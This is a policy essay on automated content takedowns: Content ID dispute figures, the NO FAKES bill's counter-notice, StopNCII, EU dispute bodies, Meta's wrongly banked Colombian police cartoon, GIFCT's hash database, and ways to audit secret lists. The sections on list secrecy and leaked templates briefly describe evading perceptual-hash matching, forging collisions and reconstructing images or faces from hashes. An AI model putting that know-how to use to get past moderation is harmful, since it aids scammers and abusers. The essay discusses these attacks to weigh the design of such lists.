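In 2025 YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims, 14% more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes, or about 8.7 million. Uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of the time. 10,698 claims reached the last stage, at which the claimant must sue or let the video return, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

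In most of these wins, nobody rules that the claim was wrong. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* explains that a dispute resolves in the uploader's favour when the claimant releases the claim or misses the deadline. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) cites a small study by Berkowitz of 29 disputed claims, in which the claimants released eight and let the other 21 expire. An uploader who wins because the claim expires may wait the full 30 days without an answer.

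### What a low dispute rate means

YouTube uploaders dispute about five in every 1,000 claims (0.51%) and win three or four of those disputes. The low dispute rate could mean that nearly all claims are right, or that most people with a good case don't pursue it. If everyone with a good case disputes the claim, three or four claims in 1,000 are wrong, but YouTube's published figures would be the same if about 100 were wrong and only one in 30 people with a good case disputed.

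Uploaders may give up because a failed appeal can bring a strike, and YouTube threatens penalties for repeated or malicious appeals. Many others may not care, because claimants choose to take the advertising revenue in over 90% of cases and the video stays online. For example, somebody who posts a wedding video with a pop song in the background loses nothing by ignoring the claim.

Dispute rates vary with the type of claim. The 9.9% objection rate for YouTube's public copyright form was nearly 20 times the Content ID rate, although a counter-notice takes more effort than a Content ID dispute. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual Content ID claims and 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. TorrentFreak suggests that human involvement triggers more complaints. Claimants may also make more mistakes by hand,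 or use manual claims for harder cases.

YouTube could test whether claims go undisputed because they are accurate or because uploaders are deterred from disputing them, by having independent reviewers check a random sample of undisputed claims. It could also tell a random half of uploaders that losing an appeal won't bring a strike, and see whether they appeal more often than the rest. Outsiders can upload music whose legal status they already know and count how many uploads are claimed.

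Arnórsson and colleagues ran that last test and reported the results in a preliminary draft dated July 2026. Content ID generally recognised the music correctly, but it flagged nearly half of the uploads it should have let through, often because the rights information in its database was incomplete or unverified. For example, YouTube doesn't ask claimants when a copyright expires, so a claim can stay in place after the expiry date until somebody disputes it. The system flagged about 90% of works represented by major labels but only about 50% of other labels' works.

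The draft shows that wrong claims can be common in some categories without producing many disputes. It doesn't show that half of all claims are wrong, since the figure covers only test uploads that should have passed, and most ordinary claims probably concern music still in copyright. If YouTube announces a low dispute rate for likeness claims, the public should ask for a similar test before taking the rate as proof of accuracy.

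### The counter-notice in the NO FAKES bill

S. 4591 would give uploaders a formal way to object, on harder terms than claimants face. The singer can sign her notice electronically, while the comedian has to sign his counter-notice by hand in front of a notary. According to the committee's text, published by the U.S. Senate, he must also:

- give his address, telephone number and email address;
- state that the video isn't a digital replica, that the singer authorised it, or that an exception or another legal defence covers it, with a short explanation;
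- accept the jurisdiction of the federal court for the area where he lives, and agree to accept legal papers from the singer.

Even then, the bill doesn't require the platform to restore the video. If the platform "opts to replace the removed material", it must promptly send the singer a copy of the counter-notice, including the comedian's contact details, and wait at least 14 days. The bill sets no deadline for restoring the video. If the singer sues, the platform has to take the video down or keep it down to preserve its safe harbour, before any judge has considered whether it is satire.

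Copyright law gives uploaders more protection. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*, YouTube must restore a video after a counter-notice unless the rights holder sues.

The wait could apply even when the platform knows it made a mistake. The safe harbour describes only one way to restore a video, which begins with a notarised counter-notice and takes two weeks. If a reviewer watched the overdraft video the next morning and recognised the joke, the platform would seem to risk losing its protection by restoring the video then.

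The bill also doesn't specify what happens to the fingerprint. The counter-notice concerns the comedian's own upload, while the staydown duty covers all later copies that match. If the platform restores his video and a fan posts the same file, the bill leaves unclear whether the platform should remove the fan's copy.

In June the Judiciary Committee rewrote much of the bill but kept the notary, the 14-day minimum and the word "opts". It made two small changes in uploaders' favour. Uploaders can now cite the bill's new protection for coincidental lookalikes in a counter-notice. The original text made uploaders abroad accept any US court district where the platform could be found. The new text refers to districts where the uploader can be found, so a comedian in London may no longer have to accept a court in California.

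Coons and Blackburn have defended the bill mainly by citing its exceptions and the hearings and amendments behind it, and have said little about these steps. The steps make sense against the casino scammer, who won't visit a notary or give his address and so can't use a counter-notice to restore his clips. A singer who wants to sue also needs to know whom to sue and in which court. But the same requirements would be just as effective at stopping an anonymous critic of a local official from restoring a clip.

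### No counter-notice for intimate images

The Take It Down Act has no counter-notice process for people whose content is wrongly reported, such as an adult performer whose former partner reports videos she published herself. According to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, the FTC expects platforms to make removal requests easy to submit, give each one a tracking number, and tell the requester whether they removed the image and, if not, why.

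All of these steps serve the person who made the request. None requires a platform to tell the performer that it removed her video or to consider her objection. A platform can let her use its ordinary appeal process, but the threat of a penalty gives it little reason to restore the video.

The FTC also advises platforms to consider hashing the images they remove, so that copies can't reappear, and to share the hashes with StopNCII where appropriate. A platform that follows this advice after a false request could spread the mistake to other companies.

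StopNCII doesn't seem to have a procedure for uploaders to contest a hash, and it would struggle to run one without the picture. Only the person who created the case can withdraw the hash, so a performer whose former partner made a false entry would depend on that partner to withdraw it.

Each platform can decide that her video is lawful and ignore the hash, but that decision applies only to that platform. If all 17 of StopNCII's partners used the hash, she might have to persuade each of them separately. Under Ofcom's code, platforms should try to get wrong hashes removed, but StopNCII would have to rely on the platform's claim that the hash is wrong.

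### Europe's dispute bodies

In the European Union, the comedian could challenge the platform's decision before a certified dispute body under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, usually free of charge. The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the body's ruling. According to Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, eight member states have certified nine such bodies.

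Platforms correct far more mistakes through their own appeals. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports European Commission figures showing that platforms reversed nearly 50 million, or about 30%, of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the fullest recent figures from a dispute body. Between April 2025 and March 2026 the centre received more than 24,000 disputes and made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average. It reviewed nearly 600 cases of removed content and disagreed with the platform in 52% of them. This doesn't mean that half of all removals are wrong, because people who appeal tend to have better cases than those who don't.

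In one case, a Czech photographer contested Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in December 2025. The nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The centre recommended restoring the photograph for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

In 7,378 cases, or 72% of its decisions, the centre found for the user only by default, because the platform hadn't sent the disputed content. The centre doesn't consistently learn whether platforms act on its decisions, and says frustrated users write to it every week. YouTube had earlier objected that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, but YouTube has since sent its first cases.

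User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found 84.4% of platforms' decisions unjustified in 2025. Two of its staff helped write the article by Eder and colleagues that reports this figure. Users again won many of the cases by default, but when User Rights examined a case on its merits, it disagreed with the platform 72.1% of the time.

The effect of winning a dispute depended heavily on the platform. TikTok followed User Rights' recommendations in about 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. The bodies can't make a platform restore a video, but they can publish how often each one ignores them, which may embarrass a company into cooperating.

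Appeals Centre Europe might not even accept the comedian's dispute, because it excludes disputes about impersonation and copyright. If YouTube removed his video under its privacy rules, he could argue that neither exclusion applied.

| Process | Who is told | Who decides | How long it takes | What the uploader reveals | Is the entry corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube likeness claim | The uploader | YouTube | Not stated | His reason for disputing | Her face is a correct entry, so later copies match again |
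| YouTube Content ID | The uploader, and the claimant if he disputes | The claimant, unless it sues | Up to 30 days for a dispute and 7 for an appeal | His reasons, and sometimes a verification | No, the claim on his video simply ends |
| S. 4591 (bill) | The uploader and the claimant | The platform, unless the claimant sues | At least 14 days | Notarised signature, address, phone and email | The bill doesn't say |
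| Take It Down Act | The person who asked for the removal | The platform | The Act provides no process | Nothing | The Act doesn't require it |
| StopNCII | Anyone the platform chooses to tell | Each platform | Depends on the platform | Depends on the platform | Only if the person who made the entry withdraws it |
| EU dispute body | The uploader and the platform | The body, but the platform can ignore it | 65 days on average at Appeals Centre Europe | An account and a short form | No, a decision covers one post or account |
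| Meta's matching lists | The uploader | Meta, and in rare cases its Oversight Board | About a month in the case below | His appeal | In the case below, only after the Board stepped in |

### The Colombian police cartoon

The clearest public record of a wrong entry comes from Meta. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It showed the national police crest altered to depict three officers beating a person on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick").

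Meta removed the comment in January 2022, 16 months after it was posted. Only three people had viewed it, and nobody had reported it. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the picture matched an entry in a Media Matching Service bank that Meta kept for criminal organisations. These banks are lists of hashes that Meta's software compares with posts. Meta set up the Board to review its moderation decisions, and the Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company.

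A human reviewer mistakenly proposed the cartoon for the bank. Meta required two reviewers to agree before adding an image to this kind of bank, so a second reviewer apparently made the same mistake. Meta's systems then removed identical copies of the cartoon across Facebook.

Users appealed against 215 of those removals, and Meta's reviewers sided with them in 210 cases, or 98%. The user whose case reached the Board seems to have been one of the other five. His reviewer dropped the claim about criminal organisations but upheld the removal for inciting violence, and Meta later admitted that this was also wrong.

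Each successful appeal restored one post, but the cartoon stayed in the bank. Meta's alarm for entries with many successful appeals alerted an engineering team at around the time of the removal. A month later, when the Board asked about the case, nobody had reviewed the entry. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the staff who could correct it.

Meta did not remove the cartoon from the bank, restore the remaining posts or cancel the penalties on people's accounts until then. It wouldn't let the Board publish the total number of removals, arguing that the figure didn't accurately reflect the quality of its system. If one person in ten appealed, Meta would have removed about 2,150 copies.

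The Oversight Board made three nonbinding recommendations in September 2022. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* gives the company's response, last updated in June 2023.

| The Board's recommendation | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| Reassess entries that attract many appeals and lose most of them | Accepted in part. Some teams already did this, and Meta expected more to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a few successful appeals so that staff can check it. |
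| Limit the time between flagging a wrong entry and removing it | Accepted with different standards for each bank. For some established banks, staff pick out heavily appealed entries within 48 hours. |
| Publish the rate of mistaken entries for each policy | Refused. Meta said that figures for separate banks could confuse people without enough context. |

The circuit breaker is the right kind of remedy. If Meta had set it to pause any entry once eight of the first ten appeals succeeded, the cartoon would almost certainly have triggered it. If Meta had also restored everything the entry had removed, the other 205 people wouldn't have needed to appeal. Restoring those posts is essential because Meta's software can scan old posts as well as new ones, and may remove hundreds of copies before the first appeal arrives.

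But a circuit breaker works only if people appeal. An entry that removes six videos by six nervous uploaders would never reach ten appeals.

Meta also keeps "ignore" banks of pictures that its reviewers have cleared, so that its software doesn't remove them again. Once the comedian wins his dispute, YouTube could similarly store a fingerprint of the overdraft video and let fans' copies through. A person would still need to review a copy that a stranger posted as genuine footage of the singer.

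Meta uses the same kind of bank for deepfakes. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an explicit AI image on an Instagram account devoted to AI pictures of Indian women. Meta automatically closed a user's report after 48 hours without reviewing it, then closed the appeal the same way. It removed the image and added it to a bank only after the Board took the case. It had also taken an outside body to get Meta to correct its banking of the lawful cartoon.

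### How many matches people should check

Human review can catch a wrong entry before anybody has to appeal. Under Ofcom's draft guidance on matching intimate images, reviewers decide whether particular matches are intimate image abuse. They also recheck samples of past decisions, including those made by software, to see how well the whole system works. The sampling isn't meant to settle individual complaints.

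In its guidance, Ofcom asks platforms to consider how quickly they can reverse a wrong decision when they choose how many matches to check, along with loose thresholds, unverified hashes and the harm a mistake would do to the uploader. It also wants reviewers to examine some images that the software didn't flag, so that the platform learns what the software misses.

How quickly a platform can reverse a wrongful removal should affect whether it checks a picture before removing it. Removing first does limited damage if the platform can restore the picture within an hour of a complaint, but if appeals take 65 days, the check should come first.

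Which matches people review matters more than what share they review. Suppose a platform gets 10,000 matches a month and its staff review a random 1%. If one wrong registry entry causes 200 of those matches, staff have about an 87% chance each month of seeing at least one. If it causes only ten, the chance falls to about 10%, and the mistake could easily last for months. Reviewing the first match for every entry would expose either mistake immediately, as long as the reviewer recognised it.

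Ofcom's code requires this first review only for unverified hashes. The Colombian cartoon would have counted as verified under the code, because Meta's reviewers had looked at it and put it in the bank.

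## Who can inspect the list

Meta corrected the Colombian cartoon's entry only after the Oversight Board, which can question the company about individual posts, asked about it. Lists that several companies share usually have no outside body that can do this. The longest argument about this concerns GIFCT's database of terrorist material, and people have proposed a similar one for deepfakes.

### How GIFCT's database works

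GIFCT shares the entries in its hash database only with members that have signed an information-sharing agreement. Technology companies founded GIFCT in 2017 and still fund it. When a member company finds terrorist material on its service, it hashes the file, labels the hashes and adds them to the database if the material fits GIFCT's published categories. GIFCT can also create entries. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists 23 services that use the database or are connecting to it, including YouTube, Facebook, Zoom and the link shortener Bitly.

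If YouTube lists a propaganda video and Discord's software later matches it, Discord sends the match to a human reviewer and then decides under its own rules whether to act, according to GIFCT's description of the process.

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts). About 92% of the hashes had a label for the kind of behaviour shown. Of those labels, 76% were for glorifying terrorist acts, 16% for graphic violence, 6% for recruitment and instruction, and 2% for imminent threats. About 13% of the hashes had a label for a specific attack.

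The total number of hashes reveals little about what the list covers, because the counts vary widely between attacks. A video of a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, and related material account for 119,764 hashes, while a livestreamed shooting at a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, accounts for three. The Udaipur figure is probably so high because people shared many altered copies.

Members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but GIFCT (2025) had already reported 408,000 distinct items a year earlier. The new hashes may mostly be variants of listed material, or members may have removed about as many items as they added. Outsiders can't tell, because the latest report's chapter on the database doesn't include the number of removals. It also leaves out the number of matches, takedowns and successful appeals, so outsiders can't use it to judge the list's effects.

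### From a sanctions list to manifestos

According to Just Security, the database held over 200,000 unique hashes in the summer of 2019, and 13 companies used it. The list has since doubled if that figure is comparable to today's count of distinct items, or grown about twelvefold if it is comparable to today's count of hashes.

At first, companies used GIFCT's hash database to list only images and videos from groups under UN sanctions against Al-Qaida and ISIL. After the Christchurch attack of March 2019, GIFCT added recordings that attackers make of their own violence, whether or not they belong to a sanctioned group. It has since applied this rule to attacks on a supermarket in Buffalo and a high school in Iowa. In 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda in formats such as PDF. It now follows its own criteria instead of any single government's list.

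GIFCT's latest changes cover more than files. In 2025 it introduced a procedure for attackers who had a significant online presence but recorded nothing, and a non-disclosure agreement that lets members' investigators share other information. For 2026 it planned to study protocols for sharing web addresses and ways to analyse audio.

GIFCT had a good reason for each expansion of its database. GIFCT (2021) argued that manifestos were one example of harmful material that the database had to cover. In the same text, GIFCT acknowledged that its consultants had found a widespread view among outside experts that the database's narrow scope reflected a bias in counter-terrorism work, which focused on Islamist rather than white supremacist material. Some critics therefore helped to bring about the growth that others feared. A deepfake list could widen in the same way, from sexual images to fraud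 and then to embarrassing videos of politicians, with a reasonable argument for each addition.

### "Content cartels"

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek named the best-known criticism in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). She uses "content cartels" for platforms that cooperate to remove material or users "without adequate oversight". She describes a recurring pattern in which companies build a shared system for one severe and well-defined harm, critics raise concerns about rights, and the companies then extend the system to harms that are harder to define. She saw deepfakes as a particularly doubtful extension because synthetic media can educate or entertain, while child abuse material is harmful in every context.

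Douek's main complaints about GIFCT are that sharing spreads mistakes and that cooperation makes decisions look more legitimate than they are. A file that one company wrongly lists is much more likely to disappear everywhere, and users can't easily find out which company made the mistake. After the Christchurch attack, GIFCT's members announced that they had added more than 800 hashes, but nobody outside could check whether any were of news reports that used parts of the footage.

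She doesn't oppose all cooperation. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that one man ran from Poland, became popular with ISIS supporters. He couldn't moderate Arabic and might have had to ban the language altogether. Joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic option.

Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy and Technology objects more fundamentally in *Platforms Want Centralized Censorship. That Should Scare You*, arguing that the internet supports free expression because it is decentralised and has room for many kinds of platform. On this view, even an accurate shared list has a drawback, because it makes platforms that used to differ behave alike. GIFCT replies that each member makes its own decisions, which partly answers the objection, but a small company without enough reviewers may accept whatever a larger one has listed.

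Critics also worry that governments will influence the list. Douek reports that in 2016 a technology executive predicted that once governments heard of a central database, "they would all come knocking". Companies announced the database later that year, after European legislators threatened them with regulation. Daphne Keller, a lawyer at Stanford, argues that politicians who demand such systems seem to be holding platforms to the law, but that in practice the platforms apply rules "that aren't the law" (Stanford CIS's *The Future of Free Speech Online May Depend on This Database*). A platform can remove a video worldwide under its terms of service without involving a court, so there is no court order to contest.

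Archivists fear losing evidence. The Syrian Archive, which preserves records of human rights abuses, has fought YouTube over its deletion of more than 100,000 of the group's videos. YouTube removed those videos itself, and Douek doesn't link the removals to GIFCT's database. But a shared list could lead to the same loss on many sites at once, and because it holds only hashes, nobody could use it to recover a deleted video. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) raises the same concern and adds that Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages are more likely to have content wrongly removed.

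The best argument for keeping such lists came from a participant in the same discussion, who said that not using them probably carries larger human rights risks, particularly for children and people exposed to violence. Tech Policy Press's *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* similarly credits GIFCT's emergency procedures with limiting the spread of attackers' livestreams and manifestos.

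### What GIFCT has changed

GIFCT has answered several of its critics, though mostly by describing the list in more detail and not by letting outsiders check it.

| Complaint | GIFCT's response | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders don't know what the list contains | It publishes its categories and counts hashes by label | Outsiders can't search or examine entries |
| Nobody independent checks the entries | It sampled its hashes in 2022, invites members' feedback and commissioned a review of the database | Its 2025 report mentions no outside check of individual entries |
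| Uploaders can't contest an entry | Members must accept appeals against their own decisions | The report describes no way for an uploader to get an entry corrected |
| The list focuses on Islamist groups | It widened the categories | It gives no figures by ideology |
| Governments may influence it | It doesn't adopt any single government's list | It no longer has a section on police requests |
| The founding companies control it | It added two elected seats to its board | Meta, Microsoft and YouTube hold the other three |

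The feedback system is the closest thing to a routine check, because members can agree or disagree with an entry that another company added. At the end of 2025, about 48,000 hashes (2%) had feedback, the same share as a year earlier, and the vast majority of it was agreement. That is mildly reassuring about those entries, but the other 2.35 million had no feedback.

Researchers from START, an American terrorism research centre, led the commissioned review in 2024. It covered the inclusion criteria, members' use of the database and its overall effectiveness, which is different from examining its entries. According to VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT planned to act on the recommendations for transparency and accuracy during 2025.

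GIFCT seems to disclose less about its dealings with governments than it used to. Its *Annual and Transparency Report 2023* (2024) lists a section on law enforcement requests in its contents, but the next two annual reports have no such section. Governments also sit on GIFCT's 18-member advisory committee, where Australia is a vice-chair and the Netherlands and Germany joined recently. The committee only advises, and it is better for officials to take part publicly than to make requests in private. But without a published count of requests, outsiders can't rule out private ones.

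The "glorification" label, which Douek applied to 72% of the database in a 2021 presentation, also remains a problem. She called the term unclear, and it now covers roughly 70% of the hashes. The label might make it hard to tell a video that praises a bomber from a documentary that quotes the video.

### Why operators keep lists secret

The usual reason for keeping the list secret is to prevent evasion. PDQ's code is public, so a scammer with a copy of the list could keep altering a clip, without uploading it, until its hash was more than 31 bits from every entry. Secrecy only slows him down, because he already has the reported clip and can compute its hash himself, or upload new versions and see which stay up. Publishing the list would mainly save him the risk of losing accounts while testing, and would help people who don't know which files are listed.

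A public list would also help saboteurs, who could make harmless-looking pictures that match its entries and post thousands of them to overwhelm the reviewers. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that forged matches to chosen PDQ and PhotoDNA codes.

Operators have more self-interested reasons for secrecy too. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy that also assessed GIFCT, studied Lantern, a programme through which companies share signs of child exploitation. BSR warned that openness could expose participating companies to legal scrutiny and attract governments that want user information. It suggested publishing some details and sharing others only with a selected group. Legal scrutiny of a company's mistakes is arguably a benefit, so this reason deserves less weight than the risk of evasion.

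Perceptual hashes can also reveal what they represent. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite work that rebuilt recognisable pictures from PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash codes, although their own attempt with PDQ rarely recovered enough to identify the original. GIFCT says in its public description of its database that nobody can reverse-engineer a hash to recreate the original, which is a fair summary for cryptographic hashes but too strong for perceptual ones.

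Access to the list matters most for intimate images. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2025) found that low-budget attacks can use generative AI to reconstruct pictures from the perceptual hashes these tools use. They propose secure hash matching, in which cryptography lets two parties find matches without revealing their hashes to each other.

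StopNCII currently sends its hashes to every partner, so a thief needs to break into only one of them to get the whole list. Secure matching would remove that risk, but platforms wouldn't hold the list and so couldn't check it for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of entries arriving in one night.

Secrecy does the most harm when mistakes are hard to notice. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that lists child abuse images, listed the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions. Douek describes how internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia page and accidentally stopped most people in Britain from editing Wikipedia. People noticed because the disruption was so obvious. If hash matching had removed the same picture from a few fan accounts, the account owners would have had little reason to suspect that a list was responsible.

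### If faces and voices leak

YouTube's identity registry stores a selfie video and a template for each enrolled person. A leak of the video would be worse than a leak of the template, because the video is a clean recording of the face that could be used to make the deepfakes the person enrolled to prevent.

A thief who has the template and access to the same recognition network could use it in three ways:

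- He could search photographs for the person, and might connect a teacher's name to an anonymous account that shows her face.
- He could test fakes privately until they scored below the match threshold.
- He could try to rebuild the face. Mai, Cao and colleagues (2018) did this in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*. Their rebuilt faces passed a face check against the original photograph about 95% of the time, and against a different photograph of the same person 58% of the time, at a setting that wrongly accepted one stranger in 1,000.

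If the list were stolen, the main harm to a famous singer, whose face is already everywhere, would be that it helps people test fakes. A private person who enrolled after a stalker made a deepfake of her could lose much more, because she can't change her face as she could a stolen password. The platform could retrain its network and issue new templates so that the old ones no longer helped anyone evade its registry, but thieves could still use the old network to search for her. Voice templates carry similar risks, since one could link an anonymous podcast to its presenter.

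European data protection law treats biometric data used to identify someone as a special category. A company can use it only with explicit consent or under one of a few narrow exceptions, and must tell people about a breach that puts them at high risk. Enrolled people can give that consent, but the "legitimate interests" that YouTube cites for scanning everyone else aren't among the exceptions.

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, describes a similar case in its guidelines on video devices, a hotel whose cameras recognise VIPs who agreed to it. The Board considers the system unlawful unless all the other guests have consented too, since it has to scan them to find the VIPs. The example doesn't depend on how long the data is kept, so a platform may not avoid the problem by discarding strangers' data at once. Applied strictly, the same reasoning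 would make an identity registry very difficult to run in Europe.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Illinois has the strictest state law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers face scans and voiceprints. Companies must get written permission and must delete the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. YouTube's three-year limit on storing enrolled people's data matches the longest period Illinois allows.

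Illinois's biometric privacy law gives strangers less protection than European law does. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against a man who had never used Facebook but appeared in his friends' photographs. It held that the law didn't cover Facebook's measurements of his face, because Facebook couldn't use them to identify him. A registry operator that measures a passer-by's face, finds no match and discards the measurements could make the same argument.

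### Checking a list without publishing it

The simplest of several ways an operator can let outsiders check a secret list is an audit. Auditors draw a random sample of entries, look at the original files and report how many belong on the list. If they examine 3,000 items and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one item in 1,000 is wrong. For GIFCT's 408,000 items, that would still leave room for up to about 400 errors.

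Checking the sample should be affordable. At five minutes per item and $40 an hour, it would cost $10,000, or about 5% of the $215,588 that GIFCT spent on the database and incident response in 2025. The missing originals are a bigger obstacle. GIFCT doesn't store them, and members delete them when their retention periods end. GIFCT says members may then remove the hash but don't have to, and nobody can check a hash that stays on the list after its original is deleted.

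According to the IWF's *All-time hash data*, its staff view every image and a separate team reviews their assessments. These checks are internal, but they make the IWF easier to audit because somebody has looked at the material and an outsider could ask to look again. The outside audit of the American child abuse list had the same advantage.

Auditors also see only what the operator shows them. The Global Network Initiative assesses how well its members respect privacy and free expression. Douek recalls that its assessments missed the extent of the US government surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, and that EFF, a founding member, resigned over this. Auditors of a deepfake list should therefore choose their own sample, from recent matches as well as from entries.

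Another design accepts an entry only when two independent bodies list it. For its abandoned photo-scanning plan, Apple promised to use only hashes supplied by at least two child safety organisations that weren't controlled by the same government, so that no single government could add a picture of a protest. Apple also planned to publish a code for the whole list so that people could confirm that every phone used the same list.

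The rule works well against coercion but catches fewer fakes. If two bodies each know about 60% of the fakes in circulation and learn of them independently, only 36% appear on both lists. The singer would have to report the casino clip twice and wait for both bodies. The rule also helps less than it seems to if the bodies copy from each other or make the same mistake, as two reviewers at Meta apparently did with the cartoon.

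Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer proposed a cryptographic approach in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023). They designed it for encrypted services, where software would compare users' files with a list that users can't see. The scheme has three parts:

- The service can prove that particular outside groups approved the list it is using. If it later swaps in a different list, the proof no longer works.
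- The service can prove that a particular lawful file isn't on the list, without revealing what is.
- Users eventually learn if the system wrongly matched one of their files.

Under this scheme, a broadcaster worried that its report on the casino scam is on a shared list could get proof that it isn't, which an audit of a sample couldn't provide. With a perceptual hash, an entry 20 bits away would also block the report, so the operator would have to prove that no entry falls within the matching threshold of the report's hash. The broadcaster would also need a new proof as the list grew. If anyone could request unlimited proofs, scammers would use them to test altered clips, so the operator would have to restrict who could request them or how often.

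| What goes wrong | Audit of a sample | Two bodies must list each file | The cryptographic proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator secretly adds one file | The audit will probably miss it | The rule stops it, if somebody checks the operator's list against both bodies' lists | The outside groups' approval no longer fits the list |
| A government makes one body add a protest video | The audit will probably miss it | The rule stops it, unless the other body gives in too | The groups stop it only if they notice it before approving the list |
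| A lawful news report may be listed | The audit can't settle one case | The rule can't settle it | The operator can prove that the file isn't listed |
| Every reviewer honestly mistakes satire for deception | The audit finds it only if the auditor judges better | The entry gets through | The entry gets through |

The bottom row matters most for deepfakes, and no design handles it well. Cryptography can prove who approved an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but judging whether the approval was right still takes a person who knows the context. StopNCII's list is an extreme case, because the outside groups could certify only that its hashes arrived through the proper form.

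### Could a likeness registry be more open?

An identity registry avoids part of this problem. An entry for the singer is correct if the stored face is hers and she agreed to enrol, and an auditor could check both from her ID, her selfie video and her consent form. The disputed judgements come later, when somebody asks YouTube to remove a video, so the public needs to inspect those requests more than the stored faces.

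Enrolled people can also agree to let the platform name them, which anonymous victims can't reasonably accept. A public register could list each person who agreed, their enrolment date, and how many matches, removal requests, refusals and reversals followed. If a mayor's office asked YouTube to remove 40 videos in the month before an election and YouTube refused 35, voters and journalists would learn this without seeing any biometric data.

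Whether a registry publishes the names of the people enrolled should depend on who they are. A teacher with a stalker has good reasons to keep her enrolment private, and a full public list would show scammers which celebrities aren't enrolled and can be imitated safely. Officeholders and candidates have a weaker claim to privacy about how they use a removal tool, and a platform could make disclosure a condition of their enrolment. In March, YouTube instead refused to tell reporters who was in its pilot group for politicians and journalists. If disclosure were required, some politicians might decline to enrol and report fakes by hand, as they could before, which seems acceptable.

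Platforms could also publish the requests themselves. Lumen, a research project that began at Harvard, already collects copyright and other takedown notices from companies such as Google, and researchers use it to find false ones. A similar archive for likeness claims could record who complained, what kind of video it was, which exception the uploader cited and what the reviewer decided. It would have to leave out private people's names, the uploader's contact details and anything sexual.

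Even a list of known fakes could be more open where the material isn't intimate. GIFCT already publishes the place, date and number of hashes for each attack it labels, and this doesn't help anyone recover the footage. An entry for a fake could similarly read "AI video of a named singer promoting an online casino, reported 3 December, removed as fraud". The singer would probably welcome it as a public warning. If an entry read "AI video of a named mayor auctioning potholes, removed as deceptive", anyone who had seen the video could object that it was a joke.
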